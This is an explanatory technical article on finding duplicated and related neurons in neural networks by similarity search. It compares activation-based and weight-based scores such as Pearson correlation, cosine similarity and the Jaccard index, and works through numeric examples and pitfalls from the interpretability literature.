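# Comparing Neurons by Similarity Search: Finding Duplicated and Related Features in Neural Networks

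## What a neuron computes, and what it means for two neurons to be alike

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the numbers it receives. The network's weights determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are good, and nobody decides in advance what each neuron will do. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have to work that out afterwards. They have found neurons that respond to curves in images, to a comma just before the current word, or to medical text, and a great many that are hard to describe briefly.

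Similarity search scores pairs of neurons by how alike they are, so a researcher can examine the highest-scoring pairs instead of studying neurons one at a time. Within a network, a high score can point to neurons that duplicate each other's function. Between networks, if someone already knows what a neuron in an older model does, they can start by checking whether its closest match in a new model has the same function. The results depend on what the score measures, because two neurons can be identical by one reasonable measure and opposites by another.

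### The neuron as a function

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each token's vector separately. A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 neurons.

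In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the activation of a single neuron is

$$a(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{in} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that the layer receives for one token. The input weights $\mathbf{w}_{in}$ determine which pattern in $\mathbf{x}$ the neuron detects. Their dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ multiplies each entry of $\mathbf{x}$ by the matching weight and adds up the results. The bias $b$ shifts the total. In GPT-2, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds $a(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_{out}$ to the layer's output, where $\mathbf{w}_{out}$ are its output weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes this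 as the activation times one fixed vector. The input changes only how much of that vector the neuron adds.

A neuron in a toy network with two-entry vectors might have input weights (2, −1), a bias of −1 and output weights (0, 3). For the input (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, GeLU turns this into 1.40, and the neuron adds (0, 4.20). For the input (0, 1), the sum is −2, the activation is about −0.05, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

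Newer models often use gated neurons, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the language model that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. It computes one value from the input with each set and multiplies the two values, so one acts as a gate on the other. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and when it is negative, the neuron adds a vector pointing the opposite way from its output vector. In convolutional image networks, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has one activation per position.

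### From the function to a response vector

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ reflects everything the earlier layers have done with the text, so a neuron and everything upstream of it form one function from text to a number. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SVCCA* that a table of this function's value for every possible input would describe the neuron completely. Nobody can make such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token passages, and language models read passages of many thousands of tokens.

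Raghu and colleagues settled for a finite list. The researcher fixes a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the probe inputs, and records the neuron's activation on each:

$$\mathbf{z} = (a(x_1), \dots, a(x_m))$$

This response vector stands in for the whole function. If the probe inputs for the toy neuron are (1.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), its response vector is (1.40, −0.05, 0.84, −0.16). Real response vectors are much longer. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens of text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens for each pair of models.

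Two neurons that agree on every probe input can still differ on other inputs, and the choice of probe inputs determines which differences show up. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists this dependence on the dataset and its size among the weaknesses of activation statistics, and adds that small changes in the weights can make these statistics fluctuate, especially on inputs near the point where a neuron switches on. Raghu and colleagues defended the dependence on data because they wanted to know how a neuron represents, say, natural images, and had little interest in its behaviour on random noise. That is reasonable, but different features often occur together in natural data, which can make the neurons that detect them look alike. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) imagines one neuron that detects the texture of fur and another that detects the bodies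 of dogs. On photographs in which most of the fur belongs to dogs, their response vectors would nearly coincide. Distinguishing them would take photographs of fur without dogs, such as pictures of cats or fur coats.

### Three senses of "the same"

When people call two neurons the same, they can mean that the neurons fire on the same inputs, have the same weights, or have the same effect on the network's output.

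Equal weights are the strictest of these. If two neurons in one layer share their input weights and bias, they have the same activation on every possible input. But neurons can also respond alike on millions of tokens and have quite different weights. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that looked like copies of one another, including 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text, but comparing the weights turned up very few literal duplicates. Two of their explanations fit this finding. The neurons may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones, or each may compute the same thing with its own errors, so that together they give a more reliable answer.

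Two neurons that fire on the same inputs can still affect the output differently, because their effects depend on their output weights, which play no part in when they fire. Let A be the toy neuron above, and let B be a neuron with the same input weights and bias but with output weights (0, −2). A and B have identical response vectors on any set of probe inputs. Suppose that increasing the second entry of the output makes the word "war" more probable. Then B makes "war" less probable whenever A makes it more probable. On the input (1.5, 0.5), for example, A adds 4.20 to that entry and B subtracts 2.80.

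A and B are duplicates in one useful sense. Their activations are always equal, so a single neuron with output weights (0, 1) can replace the pair without changing what the network computes. But deleting B without adjusting A's output weights would triple the push towards "war", from 1.40 to 4.20.

Trained networks contain milder versions of this arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 that raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set, so they are presumably active in much the same places as the promoting neurons. A search by responses could well pair the two kinds.

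Conversely, a neuron can have one consistent effect on the output even though varied inputs activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a unit that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

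In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the inputs that activate a feature differ from the outputs it promotes. Their "features" include neurons as well as other directions inside a model. One example fires mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war, which suggests that it serves phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For thousands of features, they had a language model write some descriptions based on the inputs that activate the feature most and others based on the words it promotes. To test a description against the output, they forced the feature to a high value, let the model write, and had a judge model use the description to pick the resulting text out of three sets, two of which came from other features chosen at random. Descriptions based on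 inputs were generally better at predicting what activates a feature but worse at this second test, often by wide margins of up to 15–30%. Comparing neurons by their response vectors therefore leaves out a good part of what they do.

A shared label is even weaker evidence that two neurons are alike than a shared response vector. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) notes that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are close in meaning, but that a model may need a separate detector for each kind of stripe to tell the two animals apart.

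### What a search hopes to find

Some searches are meant to find duplicates, which are neurons that can be merged with another neuron without changing what the network computes. They may need rescaling first, because neurons with different weights can have the same effect on the network. For example, if a neuron uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

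More often, the search finds neurons that are related but not duplicates. Olah and colleagues use the word "family" for features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their main example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier, which respond to curves at different angles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family of fifteen neurons in an early layer of the same network, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or blurred one on the other. Members of such a family can have dissimilar response vectors, since an image that excites one may not activate another. They are related by rotation. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated the images that excite one curve detector, it stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. A search that only compares activations on the same images can miss this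 relationship.

Researchers call a neuron universal if it has a close match in independently trained networks, by a stated measure and threshold. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows detectors like those in InceptionV1 in three other image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), all at 29% to 33% of the network's depth.

Those detectors also came up in an online forum, after the writer of a post remarked that looking for matching structures in two networks sounds like a hopeless computation. A commenter suggested starting with the synthetic images researchers already had, each with a fine and a coarse side at a chosen angle, which make the high-low frequency detectors respond in a smooth, known pattern. One could show the same images to a second network and look for the neuron with the most similar responses. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two response vectors point in exactly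 the same direction, should identify it. Checking every neuron in turn is not hard. The number of candidates grows very rapidly only when one tries to match whole groups of connected neurons at once, and that growth might be avoidable if most neurons have just one plausible counterpart. The commenter was less sure about text, where it is less clear how to construct equivalent inputs.

The doubt about text has proved manageable, since Gurnee et al. and Dravid et al. use large amounts of ordinary text as probe inputs. A more serious difficulty, raised in the forum reply, is that the activations of single neurons may not be the right thing to look at, because networks also hold interpretable information in other forms, such as directions in the activation space of many neurons.

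### When a neuron is not the natural unit

A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons. One reason to study directions is that some neurons are hard to interpret on their own. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but when each was present only rarely, it stored additional ones along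 directions that were not at right angles, which caused some interference between them. How much superposition occurs in large networks is disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples.

Researchers usually respond to superposition by training a second model, most often a sparse autoencoder, to represent a network's activations using a few active features from a large learned set. They can compare these learned features the same way they compare neurons, by recording their activations on probe inputs.

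Superposition would make it harder to find matching neurons, even in networks that have learned the same concepts. Suppose two networks both represent cats, cars and dogs, but one has a neuron for cats and cars while the other has a neuron for cats and dogs. Neither neuron has a good match in the other network. Dravid and colleagues base their theory of matching on this idea. They expect a neuron dominated by one feature to recur across networks, but not a neuron that mixes many features, because each network can mix them differently.

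One way around the problem is to compare whole layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures that do this. They start from the same data as a neuron search, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, where each column is a response vector. But they give a single score to a pair of tables. The best-known are canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons in each layer that correlate best with each other, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the two layers agree on which inputs are similar. Neither score changes if the neurons are reordered or if a rotation mixes them together. Say that one layer has two neurons with response vectors **p** and **q**, of equal length and at right angles, and a second layer has (**p** + **q**)/√2 and (**p** − **q**)/√2. Apart from details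 of centering, both measures score the layers as identical, although no neuron in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any neuron in the second. Raghu and colleagues saw the same thing in two small networks that they trained from different random starting points. The most active neurons looked quite different, but the best-aligned combinations were nearly the same up to sign. Ignoring single neurons is an advantage when testing whether two layers hold the same information, but it makes the measures useless for matching individual neurons. The measures also ignore the fact that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is what distinguishes the neurons from all the other directions in a layer.

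## Scoring two neurons by their responses to the same inputs

Matching individual neurons means comparing their response vectors two at a time. Corresponding entries must be responses to the same piece of text or image. Pearson correlation is the usual score. It is good at finding neurons that are copies up to scale, but a few very large activations can distort it.

### Recording comparable responses

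Most searches in language models take their probe inputs from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Gurnee and colleagues, uses 5 million tokens of it, a twentieth as many as the original. To check how much the sample size matters, Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, on samples of 1,000 to 100 million tokens, and looked at how much the set of matches changed from one size to the next. The set became steadily more stable as the samples grew, and they chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. A neuron that fires on one token in a million would still fire only about ten times in a sample of that size.

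Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues named as an obstacle to comparing them. Dravid and colleagues handle this by cutting the text only where both models cut it. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable news" into "un", "believable" and " news", and another splits it into "unbeliev", "able" and " news". The only cut they share comes before " news", so the aligned pieces are "unbelievable" and " news". Dravid and colleagues then average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each piece. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, instead kept only the activation on the last token of each word. If a neuron fires on "un" but not on "believable", averaging halves its response, and keeping only the last token discards it.

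In a convolutional image network, each position in the image supplies an entry of the response vector. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with 55 × 55 positions in the first layer, so one image gave 3,025 numbers per neuron. The networks shared an architecture, so their positions lined up automatically. For networks with grids of different sizes, *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) stretches the smaller activation map to the size of the larger one by interpolation.

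The researcher also has to decide whether to record a neuron before or after its nonlinearity. Suppose two ReLU neurons have weighted sums of (4, 3, −1, −5, −2, −6, −1, −4) and (4, 3, −5, −1, −6, −2, −4, −1) on the same eight inputs. ReLU turns both into (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so their correlation is 0.54 before the nonlinearity and 1 after it. The rest of the network receives only the values after the nonlinearity, so a search for duplicates should compare those, and Dravid and colleagues record them. The values before it mostly add information about how far a neuron is from firing.

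### Six scores on eight inputs

For two response vectors **a** and **b** with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 when the multiple is negative. Some researchers use its absolute value, which treats the two cases alike. Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the means. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$.

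Mutual information measures how much the activation of one neuron reveals about the activation of the other:

$$I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of inputs on which the first neuron has activation $a$ and the second has activation $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each neuron alone. The Jaccard index uses only whether each neuron's activation is above zero, which counts as active. It divides the number of inputs that activate both neurons by the number that activate at least one.

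Let A = (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) be the response vector of a neuron that fires on two of eight inputs. The table compares A with four other vectors: B = 2A, C = (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2), D = A + 5 = (9, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5), and −A.

| Score with A | B = 2A | C | D = A + 5 | −A | Unaffected by | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, r | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | −1 | scale, offset | √(1 − r) |
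| Absolute value of r | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | scale, offset, sign | √(1 − absolute r) |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | −1 | scale | √(1 − cosine) |
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 2 | 14.1 | 10 | nothing | the distance itself |
| Mutual information, in bits | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | scale, offset, sign | none |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | strength | 1 − Jaccard index |

A has mean 0.875 and C has mean 1.125. The numerator of the Pearson formula is 17.125 and the denominator is 18.875, so the correlation is 0.91.

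If the network only ever received these eight inputs, B, D and −A would be duplicates of A. Rescaling is enough for B. A neuron computing A can replace D if the layer also adds a fixed vector to its output, as GPT-2's layers do, because the constant 5 can go into that vector. It can replace −A if the sign of its output weights is reversed. A ReLU neuron cannot output −A, but a gated neuron can, so the absolute value of the correlation is the better score for gated neurons. C is not a duplicate, because it fires on the eighth input, where A is off, and no rescaling of A can reproduce that.

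The absolute correlation is the only score in the table that gives all three duplicates the best possible value and C a lower one. Plain correlation misses −A, while cosine similarity and the Jaccard index miss both −A and D. Euclidean distance reverses the order, making C the nearest neighbour of A. It is of little use unless the researcher first brings the vectors to a common scale. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations.

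Mutual information fails on C in a less obvious way. C's activation on an input determines A's, because A equals C when C is 3 or 4 and is 0 otherwise. C therefore contains all the information in A and some more, but it gets the same score as an exact duplicate of A. Dividing by the joint information in the pair, 1.55 bits, lowers C's score to 0.69 and leaves the duplicates at 1. Real activations are also continuous, so the researcher must sort them into bins or estimate their distribution, and the score depends on how this is done.

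Mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships that correlation misses. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by repeating their matching with mutual information. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same, so they concluded that correlation was adequate. But any sensible score should agree on the best-matched pairs, so this result is weaker support for relying on the middling correlations that make up most of a search.

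A correlation of 0.91 is also ambiguous, because it could come from a neuron like C, which has an extra trigger, or from a copy of A with some noise on every input. Telling these apart requires looking at the inputs on which the two neurons disagree. If a neuron has the same activation on every probe input, for example because it never fires, the denominator of the formula is zero and its correlation with any other neuron is undefined.

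The last column of the table matters for some fast search methods. A true metric satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) notes that algorithms can use this property to skip comparisons. Biologists often use 1 − r as a distance between genes, but *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) shows that it violates the triangle inequality. If **p** and **q** are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their sum correlates 0.71 with each of them, so it lies 0.29 from each. The route from **p** to **q** through the sum then has length 0.59, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1.

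Unlike 1 − r, its square root √(1 − r) satisfies the triangle inequality. If we subtract the mean from each response vector and scale the result to length 1, the Euclidean distance between two such vectors is √(2(1 − r)), a constant multiple of √(1 − r). Taking the root does not change which neighbour is nearest, so a search that ranks every pair can use r directly.

### Comparing the regions where neurons are active

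Hennadii Kutomanov, in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes to build the whole comparison on the Jaccard index. A ReLU neuron with input weights **w** and bias *b* is active on the set

$$AR=\{\mathbf x : \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b>0\}$$

which Kutomanov calls its activation region. Geometrically this is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Multiplying **w** and *b* by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so a neuron has the same region as any rescaled copy of itself. The region also determines everything about the neuron's response except its scale. Two regions can then be compared within a bounded box by dividing the volume of their overlap by the volume they cover together. One minus this ratio is the Jaccard distance, a true metric.

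Nobody can compute such volumes exactly for a layer with hundreds of inputs. Kutomanov estimates them by sampling points, marking each neuron as active or inactive on each one, and counting. A hashing method called MinHash shortens the resulting lists of ones and zeros. Sampling also makes the idea usable for deep networks. Neurons in the later layers of two separate networks receive different kinds of vectors, so their half-spaces do not lie in a common space, but we can still run the same inputs through both networks and record which neurons activate.

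To test the method, Kutomanov trained two small networks to classify points in a plane as inside or outside an ellipse. Each had 32 ReLU neurons and reached about 99% accuracy, although neurons with the same index had quite different boundaries. Kutomanov recorded all the neurons on 16,000 points and paired them across the networks to minimize the total Jaccard distance. The average distance was 0.16. Half of the pairs were closer than 0.1, while two pairs were more than 0.8 apart, presumably because the method gives every neuron a partner even when no good match exists. The low average is only modest evidence that the networks learned the same thing, because some of the 32 half-planes in a square will overlap closely by luck, and estimating how many requires a chance baseline.

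Kutomanov also calculates how many points a larger layer needs, using Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which limits how far frequencies in a sample can stray from the true ones for a whole class of shapes at once. For 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each, about 2.05 million points ensure, with 99% confidence, that the measured share of points activating each neuron is within 5 percentage points of the truth. The number is this large because the theory covers every possible half-space. For 2,048 neurons fixed in advance, a simpler standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same guarantee with only about 2,600 independent points. But the guarantee is too weak for many searches. An error of 5 percentage points is too large to be useful for a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons with close matches in other networks fire less often than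 most.

Discarding response strength can also hide differences between neurons. A neuron with responses (0.1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a Jaccard index of 1 with A, because both fire on only the first two inputs. But the first input barely activates it, and its correlation with A is only 0.53. If we knew each neuron's exact half-space, the difference in strength would appear as a difference in the boundary, but with a finite sample, many different boundaries separate the same points.

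Kutomanov correctly argues that regions are robust because a small change in the weights moves the boundary only slightly. However, the points that switch sides count fully in the score, even though the neuron's output there is close to zero and hardly matters to the network. The problem is worse for a neuron that is often near its threshold. Kutomanov developed the method for ReLU neurons in fully connected layers and notes that other nonlinearities may require changes to the theory. A gated neuron, for instance, is rarely at exactly zero and can be strongly negative, so the researcher would have to choose a cut-off for "active", and the results would depend on it.

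### When one neuron's function is spread over several

All the scores so far compare one neuron with one other. If a second network computes the same function with several neurons together, they can miss it. Wu and colleagues address this with a pair of measures that they call neuronsim and mixedsim. For a neuron *k* and a layer *L* of another network, neuronsim is the highest absolute correlation between *k* and any single neuron in the layer:

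$$\text{neuronsim}(k,L)=\max_{j\in L}\,|r(\mathbf z_k,\mathbf z_j)|$$

For mixedsim, one finds the weighted sum of all the neurons in *L* that best predicts the response vector of *k*, by least-squares regression, and divides the length of the prediction $\hat{\mathbf z}_k$ by the length of the original:

$$\text{mixedsim}(k,L)=\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf z}_k\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf z_k\rVert}$$

The two measures differ on the earlier example of a layer that holds **p** and **q** only as the mixtures (**p** + **q**)/√2 and (**p** − **q**)/√2. If both vectors have mean zero, a neuron with response vector **p** has a neuronsim of 0.71 but a mixedsim of 1, because adding the mixtures and dividing by √2 gives back **p**.

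Wu and colleagues applied both measures to language models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. Under neuronsim, layers were similar only to other layers of the same model. Mixedsim gave the highest similarity between models of all the measures they tried. This suggests that these models contain much of the same information but divide it among their units differently.

There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. First, Wu and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the entries of each layer's output vector. In a transformer, unlike MLP neurons, these entries do not each pass through their own nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect them to match one to one. The result may therefore understate how well MLP neurons match. Second, the regression inflates mixedsim, because the fit is measured on the same inputs that determined the weights. With 1,000 neurons as predictors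 and 10,000 independent inputs, least squares would explain about 10% of the variation in pure noise, which gives a mixedsim of about 0.32. Fitting the weights on half of the inputs and scoring the prediction on the other half avoids this.

A high mixedsim also does not show how many neurons share the function. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from only a few neurons in the other network, using a regression with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. This suits a neuron search better because a researcher can examine a few partners individually, but not a whole layer.

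### Errors that come from the probe inputs

The eighth input is the only one in the worked example that distinguishes neuron A from neuron C. Without it, they would look like perfect duplicates under every score. A sample is most likely to miss rare triggers, and a larger sample of the same kind of text helps only if the trigger occurs in that kind of text.

Even when the right inputs are present, a few very large activations can leave them with little effect on the score. Suppose one neuron's responses to eight inputs are (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and another's are (0, 0, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). They never fire together, and their correlation is −0.32. If we add a ninth input that activates both at 100, the correlation rises to 0.997 and the cosine similarity to almost the same value, while the Jaccard index is only 0.2. Something similar could happen with the GPT-2 neurons that respond to the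 beginning-of-text token. If they all respond to it very strongly, their similarity scores will be high however they respond to other tokens, so it makes sense to check the scores again without that token.

The choice of similarity measure is less clear for ordinary neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with close matches in other networks are usually off and occasionally very strongly on, so their correlations depend mainly on a small number of tokens. This is partly appropriate, since a neuron affects the network most when its activation is large. Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank before applying the Pearson formula, would limit the influence of extreme values, but if a neuron is off most of the time, most of the ranks reflect tiny fluctuations around zero. It is reasonable to compute both a Pearson correlation and a Jaccard index, and to look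 more closely at pairs that score high on one and low on the other.

Sometimes an entire dataset is misleading. BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence as a vector with 768 entries. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) calls each entry a neuron and reports which sentences had the highest values for neuron 221 in different datasets. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these datasets alone would have suggested a clear but wrong interpretation of the neuron.

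Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns over four datasets. Random directions in BERT's vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no general meaning.

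They also measured how often a neuron's relationship with a word held across datasets. They sorted sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons have a stable relationship with particular words, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

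Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons one at a time, so they did not measure how often two neurons that match on one dataset fail to match on another. But their results show how this could happen. Two neurons that both favour questions about songs would match well on Quora but might respond to completely different text on Wikipedia.

A mixed collection of text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for the Pile, since the passages that activate the neurons it studies come from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could persist if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of context.

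However, mixing kinds of text can make two neurons look more similar than they are within one kind. Suppose four of eight inputs are prose and four are code, and two neurons have the responses (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 5, 6) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 6, 6). Their correlation is zero within the code but 0.98 over all eight inputs, because both are on in code and off in prose. A disagreement confined to a small part of the sample can also have little effect on the overall correlation. Mathematics makes up about 3% of the tokens in the sample of the Pile that Dravid and colleagues analysed by type of text, so two neurons could respond quite differently to mathematics and still correlate highly overall. Scoring each kind of text separately reveals both problems, but leaves fewer inputs for each score.

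The few direct tests of changing the probe data suggest that totals stay fairly stable, but individual pairs less so. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison on a second collection of English sentences and got very similar results, but these were averages over whole layers, which can stay the same even when individual matches change. Dravid and colleagues tracked individual matches between two image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once using real photographs and once using images from a generative model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones yielded about 93% as many matched neurons as the real ones, and the Jaccard index of the two sets of matches was roughly 0.8. These figures imply that about one in seven of the matches found with real images were not found with generated ones.

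## Scoring two neurons by their weights

Comparing weights needs no probe inputs. A neuron in GPT2-medium has 1,024 input weights and 1,024 output weights, far fewer than the 100 million activations Gurnee and colleagues recorded for each neuron. A rare trigger also affects the weights even if no text sample contains it. The drawback is that weights describe what a neuron would do with any vector, including vectors its layer never receives.

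The usual score is the cosine similarity of two neurons' weight vectors. The cosine of their input weights measures whether they detect the same pattern, and the cosine of their output weights measures whether they push the network in the same direction. The toy neurons A and B from the first section both have input weights (2, −1), but their output weights are (0, 3) and (0, −2), so their input cosine is 1 and their output cosine is −1. If we compared only input weights, we would miss that A and B push the network in opposite directions. We still need the input cosine, because the output cosine alone would pair A with any neuron that adds a vector in the same direction, even one that fires on completely different text.

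Neither cosine includes the bias. Changing A's bias from −1 to −3 leaves both cosines at 1, but on the input (1.5, 0.5) the weighted sum falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the neuron switches off. A search for duplicates therefore has to compare the biases too.

It is safer to keep the input cosine and the output cosine separate than to multiply them into a single score. The product is 1 when both cosines are 1, but also when both are −1, and in that case two ReLU neurons with zero biases are never on together. The product does have a geometric meaning. While a ReLU neuron is on, it applies the matrix $\mathbf w_{out}\mathbf w_{in}^{\mathsf T}$ to its input, apart from the bias, and the product of the two cosines is the cosine between two such matrices.

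### Reordering and rescaling

A layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so swapping two neurons along with their weights and biases doesn't change the function the network computes. The seventeenth neuron in one network therefore has no special relationship to the seventeenth in another, and a search has to consider every pair.

ReLU networks also allow the rescaling described earlier, by any positive number $c$, because ReLU($cz$) = $c$ ReLU($z$). *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) calls this property absolute homogeneity. Suppose one neuron has input weights (3, 4), bias 5 and output weights (1, 0), and another has input weights (0.6, 0.8), bias 1 and output weights (5, 0). They make the same contribution on every input, although the Euclidean distance between their input weights is 4.

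Normalisation removes this freedom. We divide each neuron's input weights and bias by the length of its input weights, and multiply its output weights by the same length. For the first neuron the length is 5, and the result is the second neuron. Kutomanov's *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* also begins by normalising the parameters and compensating in the next layer. Cosine similarity ignores length, but biases and the lengths of output weights are only comparable after this step. The length of a neuron's output weights shows how strongly it affects the network.

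GeLU follows the rule only approximately. With a weighted sum of 1.5, neuron A has an activation of 1.40. If we double its input weights and bias, the activation becomes 3.00, and halving the output weights makes its effect equal to that of an activation of 1.50 in the original neuron. The error is small for large positive sums, but near zero the length of the input weights changes the neuron's behaviour. Two neurons in a GPT-2 model may therefore behave differently even if their input cosine is 1 and their biases are proportional.

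### Gated neurons and their signs

The gated neurons in most current language models use a design called SwiGLU, which gives each neuron three weight vectors. Its activation is

$$a(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x)\,(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x)$$

The gate vector $\mathbf g$ and the up vector $\mathbf u$ both read the input, and the neuron adds $a(\mathbf x)$ times its output vector. SiLU, which is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, has nearly the same shape as GeLU.

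Suppose $\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x=2$ and $\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x=-3$. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the activation is −5.28 and the neuron adds −5.28 times its output vector. Reversing both the up vector and the output vector makes the activation +5.28 but leaves the contribution the same. If the gate vector is reversed instead, SiLU(−2) is −0.24, so the activation becomes +0.72 and the neuron adds a smaller vector in the opposite direction.

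Two gated neurons can have the same effect even if their up vectors have a cosine of −1 and their output vectors do too, because the two sign flips cancel. This requires their gate vectors to be the same. Training doesn't favor either choice of signs. Multiplying the up vector by any nonzero factor and dividing the output vector by the same factor also leaves the effect unchanged, but the gate vector's length has to match because SiLU is not homogeneous.

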